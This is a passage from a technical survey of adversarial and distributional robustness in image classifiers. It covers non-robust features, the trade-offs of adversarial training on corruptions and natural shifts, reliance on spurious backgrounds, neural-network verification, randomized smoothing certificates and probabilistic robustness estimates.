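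| Training pictures | Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust, ε = 0.25 | Robust, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Built from the robust network's features | Ordinary | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Built from the ordinary network's features | Ordinary | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing the training pictures alone gave an ordinarily trained network considerable robustness, though much less than adversarial training gives. The control network was more fragile than the original network at ε = 0.25, so the rebuilding procedure does not produce robustness by itself.

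The second experiment tested whether non-robust features are enough to classify ordinary pictures. The researchers perturbed each training picture so that an ordinary network assigned it a chosen wrong label, then used that label as the picture's training label. They kept each perturbation within an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, so the pictures looked unchanged. In one version they picked the wrong labels at random. In the other they used the next class on the list, so all the horses were labelled "ships" and every picture looked mislabelled to a person.

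They then trained new networks on these sets and tested them on unmodified pictures with the correct labels. Accuracy was 63.3% with random wrong labels and 43.7% with the shifted ones, compared with 10% for guessing. A network that had learned what people see in the shifted set would label horses as ships and score close to zero. The networks trained on that set must have learned much of what they used to recognise real ships from the perturbations on the horse pictures.

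Ilyas and colleagues also created the shifted set with an adversarially trained network, whose predictions rarely change under small perturbations. A network trained on this version scored 5.8% against the correct labels and 65.5% against the shifted ones, so it had mostly learned to label horses as ships. This supports their explanation, because the perturbations no longer carried many useful features and the network relied on the visible ones instead.

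Shared features can also explain why an attack computed for one network often works on another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on a shifted set made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from that set.

The experiments show that some adversarial perturbations contain useful information, but others may not. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fool one network but not others, and from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases adversarial bugs and treats them as blind spots of a particular set of parameters. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) goes further and questions whether non-robust features are really useful.

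Fragile features can cause errors even on clean pictures. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. On 10.0% of them, only the ordinary network was right, and on 4.3%, only the adversarially trained one was. When they removed the fine detail from the second group, the ordinary network got 31.8% of those photographs right, up from none. Any two networks disagree on some photographs, so fragile features may not explain the whole 4.3%. But adversarial training evidently corrects some errors while causing more than twice as many new ones.

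### Noise improves, fog gets worse

Adversarial training helps with corruptions that damage fine detail, as it should if it stops a network from relying on fragile detail, but it makes some other corruptions more harmful. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin et al., 2019) compared three networks on CIFAR-10-C, which applies the corruptions of ImageNet-C to CIFAR-10. One network was trained normally, one adversarially, and one on images with added Gaussian noise.

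| Corruption | Ordinary | Adversarial | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 68% | 83% | 92% |
| Impulse noise | 54% | 69% | 83% |
| Glass blur | 57% | 80% | 80% |
| Motion blur | 81% | 80% | 77% |
| JPEG compression | 80% | 85% | 91% |
| Brightness | 95% | 87% | 92% |
| Contrast | 82% | 77% | 57% |
| Fog | 90% | 73% | 72% |
| Average of all 15 | 77% | 81% | 83% |

Adversarial training improved accuracy on eight of the fifteen corruptions and reduced it on seven, and average accuracy rose by four points. But the adversarially trained network did worse on the measure that Hendrycks and Dietterich proposed, which averages the ratios of error rates. It scored 108, compared with 100 for the ordinary network, where lower is better. The ordinary network has an error rate of only 10% in fog, so the adversarially trained network's 27% gives a ratio of 2.7, and brightness has a similar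 effect. Researchers can therefore report that adversarial training helps or harms corruption robustness on the same data, depending on how they average.

Yin and colleagues explain the pattern in terms of frequency. Any picture is a sum of waves, from low-frequency ones that vary slowly, like the change from a bright sky to a dark field, to high-frequency ones that vary from one pixel to the next, like the texture of fur. Photographs have most of their energy in the low frequencies. Gaussian noise affects all frequencies equally, so relative to a photograph it is mostly a high-frequency change. Blur also mainly affects the high frequencies, because it removes fine detail, whereas fog and contrast changes mostly alter the low frequencies.

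They hypothesized that both adversarial training and noise training teach a network to ignore high frequencies and depend more on low ones, and they tested this in several ways.

- They added one wave pattern at a time to the test pictures. The ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The other two were much less sensitive to high frequencies, but slightly more sensitive to the very lowest.
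- They added noise limited to a band of frequencies. For one low-frequency band, the ordinary network's error rate was less than half that of the other two. With high-frequency noise, the order reversed.
- They put a filter that removes high frequencies in front of a network. It did better on noise and blur and worse on fog and contrast, as adversarial training does.

Undamaged high frequencies can help a network classify images. In another experiment, an ImageNet network reached 50% accuracy from high-frequency patterns that people can hardly see. These patterns are plausible examples of the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues describe.

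But frequency doesn't explain everything. If it did, training on noise with the same frequencies as fog should improve accuracy in fog. When Yin and colleagues tried this, accuracy fell from 74.3% to 46.3% in the thickest fog and from 96.1% to 90.9% in the lightest. They suggest that a network can do without high frequencies but not low ones, because low frequencies carry most of the information in a photograph. Another possibility is that fog has a structure that random noise with the same frequencies lacks.

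Training on more varied pictures worked better. AutoAugment is a set of automatically chosen image edits designed to improve clean accuracy, and none of them are attacks on the network. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast edits, which would have overlapped with the test. Average accuracy was still 86%, accuracy in fog was 95%, and the score on the ratio measure was 64.

Adversarial training also changes which attacks work. The most damaging perturbations were mainly high-frequency for the ordinary network, but had frequencies similar to those of natural images for the adversarially trained one. A filter that removes high frequencies may therefore stop attacks computed for an ordinary network, but an attacker can look for other attacks.

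### A smaller budget helps more with corruptions

Many early studies concluded that adversarial training doesn't help with common corruptions. Kireev and colleagues point out that these studies reused networks trained to resist strong attacks, and never adjusted ε for corruptions. When Kireev's team trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave an average accuracy of 74.5% on CIFAR-10-C. Adversarial training gave 82.7% at ε = 1/255, but at the usual 8/255 it gave 73.8%, slightly worse than ordinary training.

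They attribute this to the loss of clean accuracy. A corrupted picture is usually harder to classify than its original, so a network that does worse on originals starts at a disadvantage. With a small ε, the loss is small (95.1% to 93.3%) and the gain in stability outweighs it, but at ε = 8/255 it no longer does. The balance also depends on the network and its training, since Yin's larger adversarially trained network gained four points.

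The best ℓ2 limit in these experiments was 0.1, about a tenth the size of typical corruptions. It is surprising that training with such a small limit helps at all, because an adversarially trained network usually has little protection against attacks much larger than those in its training. The geometry of noise may explain this. Training that pushes the nearest errors further from the picture also tends to push away errors in random directions, which can be many times more distant. A modest gain against an attacker can therefore protect against much larger random changes.

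The same comparison explains a weakness of training on noise. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.05 almost always moves a CIFAR-10 picture by about 2.8. A network trained only on such pictures learns about a thin shell around each original and may not learn to handle pictures inside it. Kireev and colleagues found that such a network's loss was lowest near the noise level used in training and rose when they reduced the noise. Adversarial training covers the whole ball, including its centre. A simpler remedy is to leave half of the training pictures clean, which raised accuracy on corruptions from 80.5% to 85.0%. That is higher than the 83.4% for ℓ2 adversarial training, but the corruptions in the test include noise.

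These gains did not carry over well to larger photographs. On ImageNet-100, a subset with a hundred classes, ordinary training gave 47.5% accuracy on corrupted photographs, ℓ∞ adversarial training 47.7% and ℓ2 adversarial training 48.4%. On CIFAR-10, every method in Kireev and colleagues' basic comparison still reduced accuracy on fog and contrast. They chose each ε by its results on the test corruptions, which could have made the method look better than it was, but a separate set of corruptions led to the same results.

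Developers can combine adversarial training with varied image edits. AugMix, which mixes several edited versions of each picture, reached 86.6% accuracy on the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C and 52.3% on the ImageNet-100 version. Adding a form of adversarial training that perturbs the network's internal activations raised these figures to 88.5% and 54.8%, though most of the gain over ordinary training came from the edits.

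### Do the gains reach unaltered photographs?

ImageNet-C and AutoAttack both alter existing pictures. Taori and colleagues asked whether robustness to such changes also helps with unaltered photographs. They evaluated 204 ImageNet networks in 213 test conditions. Of these networks, 86 used a robustness method, such as adversarial training or special image edits.

A more accurate network usually does better everywhere, so they first separated robustness from accuracy. They plotted the 78 ordinary networks by accuracy on the standard test and on a shifted one, and fitted a curve β through the points. A network's effective robustness is

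ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is its standard accuracy and acc₂ its shifted accuracy. Suppose ordinary networks with 80% standard accuracy typically score 68% on the shifted test. A network that scores 80% and 75% then has an effective robustness of 7 points. They also report relative robustness, the difference between a network's shifted accuracy and that of the same network without the robustness method. If the original network scored 78% on the shifted test, the relative robustness is −3 points. The method has reduced the drop between the tests, but it has also made the network less accurate on both.

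The robustness methods gave little or no effective robustness on most natural shifts, including new photographs collected by ImageNet's original procedure and household objects in unusual positions. The main exception was training on larger and more varied datasets, though even that did not always help. Results on altered pictures predicted results on natural shifts only weakly, at most.

Adversarial training did have an effect on video, where the natural shift is closest to a small perturbation. Taori and colleagues took a clear frame and looked for the worst prediction among its neighbours, all of which looked similar to the human eye. Networks trained against ℓp attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video set and 4.9 on the other, but for the ResNet-50 networks among them, average relative robustness was −8.5 and −0.7 points. The adversarially trained networks'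 predictions were steadier from frame to frame, but ordinary networks were still right more often, even on the worst frames.

These networks date from 2020 or earlier, so the study doesn't rule out better transfer in newer ones. But *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023), which tested 55 ImageNet models, found a similar trade-off between adversarial and natural robustness among models with the same architecture. Adversarial training improved adversarial robustness, while pretraining on more data or without labels improved natural robustness.

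### The grass is a robust feature

The example of the cow on the beach suggests why adversarial training may not help with natural shifts. Grass is a spurious feature, meaning it predicts "cow" in the training photographs but is not part of what makes an animal a cow. Because grass fills much of the picture and a perturbation of 8/255 cannot turn a green field into sand, it can be a robust feature in Ilyas's sense, even though it fails when the cow is on a beach.

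In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) show that adversarial training can make a model rely more on spurious features. They analyse a linear model that predicts a number from core features, which determine the answer, and spurious features, which only correlate with the core features. If the model's weights are θ, the worst ℓp perturbation of size ε increases the absolute error on any input by ε‖θ‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. Adversarial training therefore favours weights with a small ℓq norm.

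Suppose the model can use the animal's shape and the amount of grass, and the two always agree in the training pictures. Its predictions on those pictures are the same whether it puts a weight of 1 on shape or 0.5 on each.

| Attack | Relevant norm of θ | Shape only | Half shape, half grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | Largest weight | 1 | 0.5 |
| ℓ2 | Straight-line length | 1 | 0.71 |
| ℓ∞ | Sum of absolute weights | 1 | 1 |

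Under an ℓ2 limit, spreading the weights reduces the harm from an attack by 29%, because the attacker must divide the allowed change between the two features. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the attacker can change both features by the full amount, so spreading the weights doesn't reduce the harm. But if the grass feature's values are three times as large, a weight of one third on grass alone gives the same predictions, and the ℓ∞ attack does only a third of the harm. Training against that attack then favors a model that ignores the animal's shape.

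Moayeri and colleagues also tested twenty adversarially trained image classifiers on five benchmarks that measure reliance on backgrounds or performance when backgrounds change. These classifiers relied on backgrounds more than ordinary ones did, and more so with ℓ2 training than with ℓ∞ training, as the linear model predicts. A spurious feature could improve robust accuracy when it still correlated with the label in the test images. A classifier can therefore score well under attack partly by using features that stop predicting the label in a new location.

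Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, found conditions under which ℓ∞ perturbations have the opposite effect. They studied linear classifiers with one core feature that always matches the label and one spurious feature that matches it only in some cases. To keep the mathematics manageable, they trained a classifier on clean data, perturbed the data once against it, and trained a second classifier on the result.

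A simplified example shows why the proportion matters. Suppose both features average +1 or −1, and the spurious one has the right sign in 70% of the training examples. On average, the core feature supports the right label by 1 and the spurious feature by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. An ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.3 reduces these to 0.7 and 0.1. The core feature's support is 2.5 times the spurious feature's before the perturbation and seven times after it, so training should favor the core feature more in the second classifier.

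With a stronger correlation, the result depends on which feature separates the classes more easily. If the spurious feature has the right sign in 95% of examples and is twice as large as the core one, the perturbation reduces its support from 1.8 to 1.5 and the core feature's from 1 to 0.7. The ratio between them rises from 1.8 to about 2.1, so reliance on the spurious feature should grow. If the core feature is larger, its relative support grows instead. Wang, Pan and Wang reach the same general conclusions, finding that ℓ∞ perturbations reduced reliance on the spurious feature when its correlation with the label was moderate, and also when the correlation was very strong but the core feature was easier to separate.

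These findings conflict less than they appear to, because Moayeri and colleagues also found that ℓ∞ training increases reliance on a spurious feature only when that feature is large enough. The favourable results, including some from standard adversarial training, come from artificial Gaussian data. They show that the harm isn't inevitable, though Moayeri's tests on real networks suggest it is common in practice.

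### Random training and a moving target

Training on random changes protects less against attacks than training on attacks protects against random changes. Goodfellow's digit classifiers still failed on most attacked digits after training on random noise, and in Engstrom's experiments, training on random rotations barely improved accuracy under the worst rotation. Both methods reduce the average loss, and a rare harmful change adds almost nothing to that average.

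Protection against attacks may depend on the source of the pictures. Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker can always leave a picture unchanged. If a new camera reduced the leading CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy to 60%, its robust accuracy on the new pictures would be at most 60%, whatever its leaderboard score. It could be much lower, since smaller changes might be enough to make the network misclassify the pictures it still got right.

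A network can lose robust accuracy when only the pictures change, as a result from Ilyas and colleagues shows. They trained a network on pictures built from robust features. Against attacks with the same ℓ2 limit of 0.25, its robust accuracy was 62.5% on new pictures of the same kind and 48.3% on the ordinary test pictures. This is only indirect evidence about adversarial training, because the shift was artificial and the network had ordinary training. We can't infer much from the size of the drop about how an adversarially trained network would do with a new camera.

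### Which gains can a developer expect?

Adversarial training protects against the kind of attack it uses, up to roughly the perturbation size used in training. On CIFAR-10 it also helps with noise and several kinds of blur, but it makes classifiers worse at handling fog and low contrast. It probably won't help much when a classifier has to work with a new camera or in a new country, where training on more varied photographs will usually help more.

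Other effects of adversarial training need testing in each case. The average gain on corruptions depends on ε, the dataset and how the average is calculated, and the best ε for corruptions can be much too small to stop an attacker. The network may also rely more on backgrounds, depending on the norm, the size of the background feature and how closely that feature tracked the label in training. A developer who needs protection against both attackers and fog has to measure both, because a better score on one can come with a worse score on the other.

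## What can be proved about a trained model under each kind of change?

Tests with attacks or fog cover only the changes that someone tried, while a proof can also cover untried ones. What the proof must show depends on whether an attacker or chance picks the change. A developer defending against an attacker needs to know whether any permitted perturbation changes the model's prediction for a given picture, but for random changes it is enough to know how often the prediction changes.

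Failed attacks can't settle the first question, because no attack can try every permitted picture. If each value in the cow photograph can move up or down by up to eight brightness steps, it has 17 possible levels, and the number of permitted pictures has more than 185,000 digits. Mu and Lim (2025) point out in *Get Global Guarantees* that accuracy under attack is therefore only an upper bound on robust accuracy. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a stated set changes a prediction. Certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that a model classifies correctly and for which someone has such a proof, is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

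### Checking the whole perturbation set at once

A verifier is a program that tries to prove a property of a network for every permitted input. Many networks consist of units that add up weighted inputs and replace a negative total with zero, an operation called ReLU. A unit is on when it passes its total along and off otherwise. If the on–off pattern were fixed, the network would be a linear function, and its lowest output over a box of inputs would be easy to find. But n units have up to 2ⁿ patterns. A complete verifier always finds either a proof or a counterexample, given enough time. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that complete verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks, which means that no known method is fast on all of them.

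Bound propagation avoids listing the patterns. It calculates a range for each unit's value, layer by layer, and checks whether the right class must still score highest. Suppose a tiny network has one input x, which the attacker can set anywhere from −1 to 1, and two units, a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x). The "cow" score leads the "horse" score by 1.5 − a − b. Each unit ranges from 0 to 1, so the simplest calculation gives a lead of at least −0.5, which doesn't prove that "cow" always wins. But a and b can never both be 1, because one of them is always zero, and there are two ways to use this fact.

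- **Linear bounds.** Keep each bound as a formula in x. Over this range, a is at most (1 + x)/2 and b is at most (1 − x)/2. Their sum is at most 1, so the lead is at least 0.5.
- **Branching.** Split the range at zero. When x is positive, b is zero and a is at most 1, so the lead is at least 0.5. The other half works the same way.

Linear bounds are usually too loose to settle every case in a larger network, so verifiers compute them first and branch where they fail. This combination won the field's annual contest again in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). One set of contest problems used six networks trained to be easier to certify. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test pictures per network. These are the results for three of the six networks.

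| Pictures and ℓ∞ limit | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |

A wider version of the first network had higher clean accuracy, 85.37%, but its certified accuracy was only 60.28%, because the verifier timed out on 14.33% of the pictures. The wider network may well be the more robust of the two. If every unresolved picture were safe, it would score 74.6% and the narrower one 72.6%.

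At 8/255, the certified 35.49% is less than half of the 73.71% that the leading adversarially trained network scores under attack. But 35.49% may not be the limit of what is possible, since *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) treats another family of methods, Lipschitz-based networks, as the clear leaders at this setting.

Large networks are still hard to verify. The contest includes a 138-million-parameter network, but some of its tasks change only a single pixel. The two vision transformers for CIFAR-10 have only two and three layers and clean accuracies of about 60%, and their perturbations are limited to 1/255.

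Even a finished proof depends on the correctness of the software that produced it. Eight of the 13 tools in the contest gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a required counterexample, including the winner, which did so once. A proof also may not hold for the network in use, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic but computers round their results. A picture extremely close to a decision boundary can therefore get different labels on different systems. Ladner and colleagues had to standardize the software version and hardware to decide which counterexamples counted.

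### Networks designed for a cheap proof

The Lipschitz-based networks avoid the search altogether. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. When developers know L for a network's scores, and measure both changes with the ℓ2 norm, the predicted class cannot change within a distance of

(highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 L).

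The √2 allows for the worst case, in which the highest score falls while the second-highest rises. With L = 1 and scores of 3 and 1.6, the distance is (3 − 1.6)/√2, or about 0.99. Calculating it requires running the network only once.

A useful L is hard to get. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid L for the whole network, but usually one that is much too large. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give L = 1,024, which shrinks the certified distance in the example to about 0.001. Researchers therefore build networks from layers whose constant is 1 and train them to produce large gaps between scores. Most such networks had at most 32 million parameters until Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, trained versions with one to two billion. These versions improved certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz networks at an ℓ2 radius of 1.

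### How random noise can prove a worst-case claim

Randomized smoothing works with any classifier, however large, because it uses only the classifier's labels. It starts from a base classifier f and builds a smoothed classifier g:

g(x) = the class c with the highest P[f(x + η) = c], where η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every value.

To classify the cow photograph, g makes many noisy copies, has f label each one, and returns the most common label. Let pA be the probability of that label and pB the probability of the runner-up. No perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

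R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can change the label that g gives. Suppose σ = 0.5, and f labels 99% of the noisy copies "cow" and 1% "horse". Then Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so R is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, credit the theorem to Cohen and colleagues (2019) and use a simpler version, R = σΦ⁻¹(pA), which counts every label other than the winner as the runner-up.

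The proof has to hold for every possible f, including one whose errors are in the worst possible places.

1. The attacker moves the picture by δ, which has length r. The noisy copies now cluster around x + δ. No input changes its label under f, but some inputs become more likely to occur as noisy copies and others less likely.
2. With Gaussian noise, the ratio of an input's new probability density to its old one depends only on how far the input lies in the direction of δ. The further it lies in that direction, the higher the ratio.
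3. The "cow" region, where f answers "cow", had probability pA before the move. It loses the most if it consists of the inputs with the lowest ratios. Those are all the inputs on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, so the worst region is a half-space. Any other region with the same pA swaps some of these inputs for ones with higher ratios, and so loses less.
4. For a half-space, only movement along δ matters. The probability of "cow" falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ). By the same reasoning, the probability of "horse" can rise no higher than Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ).
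5. "Cow" stays ahead until these two values meet, which happens at r = R.

In the example, a perturbation of length 0.5 can at most lower the share of "cow" votes from 99% to 90.8% and raise the share of "horse" votes from 1% to 9.2%. A perturbation of length 1.16 could bring both to 50%.

Ford and colleagues used a half-space to estimate how far a picture is from its nearest error, and the estimate could be wrong if the error set had another shape. Here the half-space is the worst case, so the result holds for every other shape. Although the noise is random, the result covers every perturbation in the ball, including any that an attacker computes with full knowledge of f. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes this as turning a probabilistic separation between classes into a deterministic guarantee.

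The guarantee applies only to g. The base classifier f could still mislabel a picture just 0.01 away from the cow, because a small region of errors hardly affects g's vote. A developer who certified g but then used f alone to save time would lose the guarantee.

### What smoothing certifies, and at what cost

For a large network, nobody can calculate pA exactly, so the developer estimates it from a sample and accepts a small chance of issuing a false certificate. Sun and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies of each picture and set this chance at 0.1%. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same label, the developer can conclude only that pA is at least 0.9993, which limits the radius to 3.2σ. Using a hundred times as many copies would raise this limit to only about 4.3σ.

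More noise allows a larger radius but makes the pictures harder to classify. In the results below, f removes the noise with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, and then classifies the denoised picture. Each figure is the share of test pictures that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certified ℓ2 radius of at least the size shown.

| Pictures | σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
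|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 28.6% | 11.2% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 19.3% | 10.3% | 4.9% |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |

The zeros come from the sampling limit. With σ = 0.25, for example, no picture can have a certified radius above 0.8. Despite its 1,000 classes, ImageNet has higher certified accuracies than CIFAR-10 at the same radius, probably because neighbouring pixels in a large photograph share much of the same information, which makes the noise easier to remove.

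These radii are small for large photographs. A change of length 1 spread evenly over 150,528 values moves each value by about two thirds of a brightness step. A change that turns one pixel from black to white has length 1.73, so a certificate with radius 1 doesn't cover it.

Sun and colleagues' own method uses a second smoothed model to choose σ separately for each picture. The prediction and the choice of σ each have a certified radius, and the final radius is the smaller of the two because the certificate is valid only while the choice of σ stays the same. On ImageNet, this method certified 60.6% of pictures at radius 0.5, 48.0% at 1.0 and 17.0% at 2.0. A fixed σ of 0.5 did slightly better at the two smaller radii but certified no pictures at 2.0. On CIFAR-10, certifying one picture took 22.6 seconds on a powerful graphics card, compared with 14.1 seconds for standard smoothing.

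Newer work has mainly made certification faster. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) presents a method that replaces much of the sampling with calculation. It is nearly ten times faster than standard smoothing and has higher certified accuracy. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports a method that is 9 to 12 times faster than diffusion-based methods. It outperforms earlier methods from an established comparison on CIFAR-10, but diffusion-based methods still certify more on ImageNet.

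### How often does a random change do harm?

If nobody is choosing the change, the developer can ask for a probability instead. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, defines the probabilistic robustness of a prediction as

PR(x) = P[f(x + δ) = f(x)], with δ drawn from a stated distribution ω inside the perturbation set.

Randomized smoothing also draws random perturbations, but Zhao classes it with worst-case methods because its purpose is to find a safe radius.

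Sampling gives a bound on PR directly. Suppose a developer adds 3,000 independent random perturbations to the cow photograph and the label never changes. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, and at any higher rate it would be lower. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. With n perturbations and no failures, the bound is about 3/n. If three of the 3,000 perturbations had changed the label, the bound would be about 0.26%.

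The 0.1% is a limit on how often perturbations change the label, and the 95% is the reliability of the procedure for setting that limit. Mu and Lim complain that the result is a probability about a probability, and that a developer has to justify both thresholds.

The calculation doesn't involve the number of pixels or parameters, so it works as well for a billion-parameter network as for a tiny one. It only requires a lot of computation when failures have to be very rare, since a bound of one in a million takes about three million draws. Several of the estimators in Zhao's survey need fewer draws because they use multi-level splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. The developer might draw perturbations, keep the 10% that bring the picture closest to an error, generate new ones similar to those, and repeat. If it takes six rounds to reach actual errors, the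 failure rate is about one in a million, and the developer has used thousands of draws instead of millions.

### The bound still leaves room for an attack

A model can fail on fewer than 0.1% of random perturbations and still have many adversarial examples, because an attacker searches for perturbations that random sampling almost never produces. In *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a ResNet-18 with both random noise and attacks on CIFAR-10 pictures that it had classified correctly. With perturbations of up to 4/255, the network kept the right label 99.71% of the time under uniform random noise, but it withstood the PGD attack on only 34.91% of the pictures. At 16/255, it was right on 97.21% of noisy copies, but AutoAttack found an error for every picture.

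The bound also applies only to the distribution that produced the draws. At the same limit of 16/255, the network's accuracy was 97.21% under uniform noise, 95.28% under Gaussian noise and 95.13% under Laplace noise, which is more often close to zero but has heavier tails. All three kinds of noise have no pattern across the picture, so a developer couldn't use the 3,000 draws to estimate how often a smear on the lens causes an error.

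Developers rarely know the true distribution, and Wang and colleagues say that all earlier work on probabilistic robustness assumed one. They propose to use the worst distribution in an allowed set:

NPPR(x) = the lowest PR(x) over all distributions ω in the set.

The result can't be higher than PR for any distribution in the set, or lower than worst-case robustness. It depends heavily on the set chosen. If the set contains every possible distribution, including those that always produce the same perturbation, the measure equals robust accuracy. Wang and colleagues used mixtures of a few Gaussian distributions over low-resolution patterns, which they enlarged to the size of the picture and squeezed to fit the limit. They then trained a small network to choose the mixture that caused the most errors. In their main comparison at 16/255, the ResNet-18's accuracy fell to 76.29%, and its failure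 rate was more than eight times as high as under uniform noise.

That figure is better treated as a warning than as a guarantee, because the search may not find the worst distribution. Letting the distribution vary with the picture should make the worst case at least as harmful, since the same distribution could still be used for every picture. Yet in one set of tests, the ResNet-18's accuracy was 84.17% with perturbations that depended on the picture and 73.25% with perturbations that did not. The search evidently missed the worst distribution in the first case, and it may have done so in others.

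*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) trains networks to raise a lower bound on PR, and gives the most extreme adversarial examples less weight than ordinary adversarial training does. It still assumes a particular noise distribution, the Gaussian, so a user with a different kind of noise would have to test the network's robustness to it.

### Why the nearest error is a poor guide to everyday reliability

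Scher and Trügler (2022) argue in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* that the distance to the nearest adversarial example can wrongly rank predictions by robustness when the changes happen by chance. Some researchers have proposed this distance as a general robustness score for individual predictions.

The error rate under random noise depends on the shape of the decision boundary as well as its distance from the input. Suppose an input has two numbers, each with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5, and the nearest error is at distance 1. If the boundary is a straight line, 2.3% of noisy copies cross it. If it is a circle centered on the input, 13.5% do, because noise can cross the circle in any direction.

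The direction of the noise also matters, even for a linear classifier. Suppose a sensor's first reading has a standard deviation of 0.5 and its second has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the decision boundary is at distance 1 in the first direction, noise causes an error 2.3% of the time. At the same distance in the second direction, the boundary is ten standard deviations away and noise almost never causes an error. An attacker who can change either reading by 1 would succeed in both cases.

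Scher and Trügler compared the two measures on two small datasets, the Iris flower data reduced to two classes and a set of radar measurements with 32 features. For each test point, they computed the distance to the nearest adversarial example and the share of 10,000 random perturbations that left the prediction unchanged. The two measures only partly agreed on how to rank the points, and the level of agreement depended on the size of the noise. Repeating the sampling 20 times gave almost identical results, so random sampling doesn't explain the disagreement. For points far from the boundary, extra distance made almost no difference to the failure rate, which was already close to zero.

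These findings don't contradict the match Ford and colleagues found between errors in noise and the distance to the nearest error, because that match was between medians over many pictures. Scher and Trügler consider single predictions, for example when an insurance company has to defend its rejection of one customer.

Scher and Trügler also warn that their sampling method will fail for inputs with many dimensions, because no sample can explore the whole region around a point. That warning applies to finding every place where a model fails, but it seems too pessimistic for estimating a failure rate, since the 3,000-draw bound is the same in any number of dimensions. For photographs, the harder task in practice is likely to be describing the perturbations realistically, which they say takes expert knowledge of each application.

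### Changes outside the specified set

A certificate that no perturbation in a set changes the label also covers random perturbations within that set, whatever their distribution. But ordinary noise can easily fall outside the set. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 moves a CIFAR-10 picture by about 5.5 in ℓ2 distance, almost five times the certified radius of 1.16 in the smoothing example.

Most style changes are even further outside what these guarantees cover. A certificate for the cow in the pasture doesn't cover an embroidered cow or a cow on a beach, and neither does a failure rate measured with random noise. To prove anything about such changes, someone first has to define them mathematically. One benchmark in the verification contest does this for slanted handwritten digits. A generative model turns an original digit and a few style numbers into a slanted digit, and the verifier checks every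 setting of those numbers within a ball. The proof covers every slanted digit the generative model can produce from those settings, but it doesn't cover real slanted digits that the model can't produce from them.

Another benchmark covers camera movements inside a room, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or a 4,000th of a degree, which are far smaller than the shake of a hand. Both benchmarks show that verifiers can handle changes other than small pixel perturbations, but only for sets of changes much narrower than "a new drawing style" or "a new camera position".

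A developer can still compute a certificate for a picture in a new style, because the calculation doesn't depend on where the picture came from. But as Brau and colleagues point out, a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a classifier confidently labels the cow on the beach "seashore", the certificate proves that no small change to the photograph will correct the mistake.

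## What can be learned from data when test inputs are shifted or attacked?

A certificate covers one prediction by a finished model. Learning theorists study an earlier step, asking how many labelled examples a developer needs before good results in training imply good results in use. They have a complete answer for ordinary test inputs, but shifts and attacks each invalidate a different part of that answer.

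### The ordinary guarantee

Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate classifiers and keeps one that labels all 2,000 training photographs correctly. If a classifier mislabels more than 1% of photographs from the same source, its chance of labeling all 2,000 correctly is below 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 in a billion. With 1,000 candidates, the chance that any such classifier labels them all correctly is below 2 in a million.

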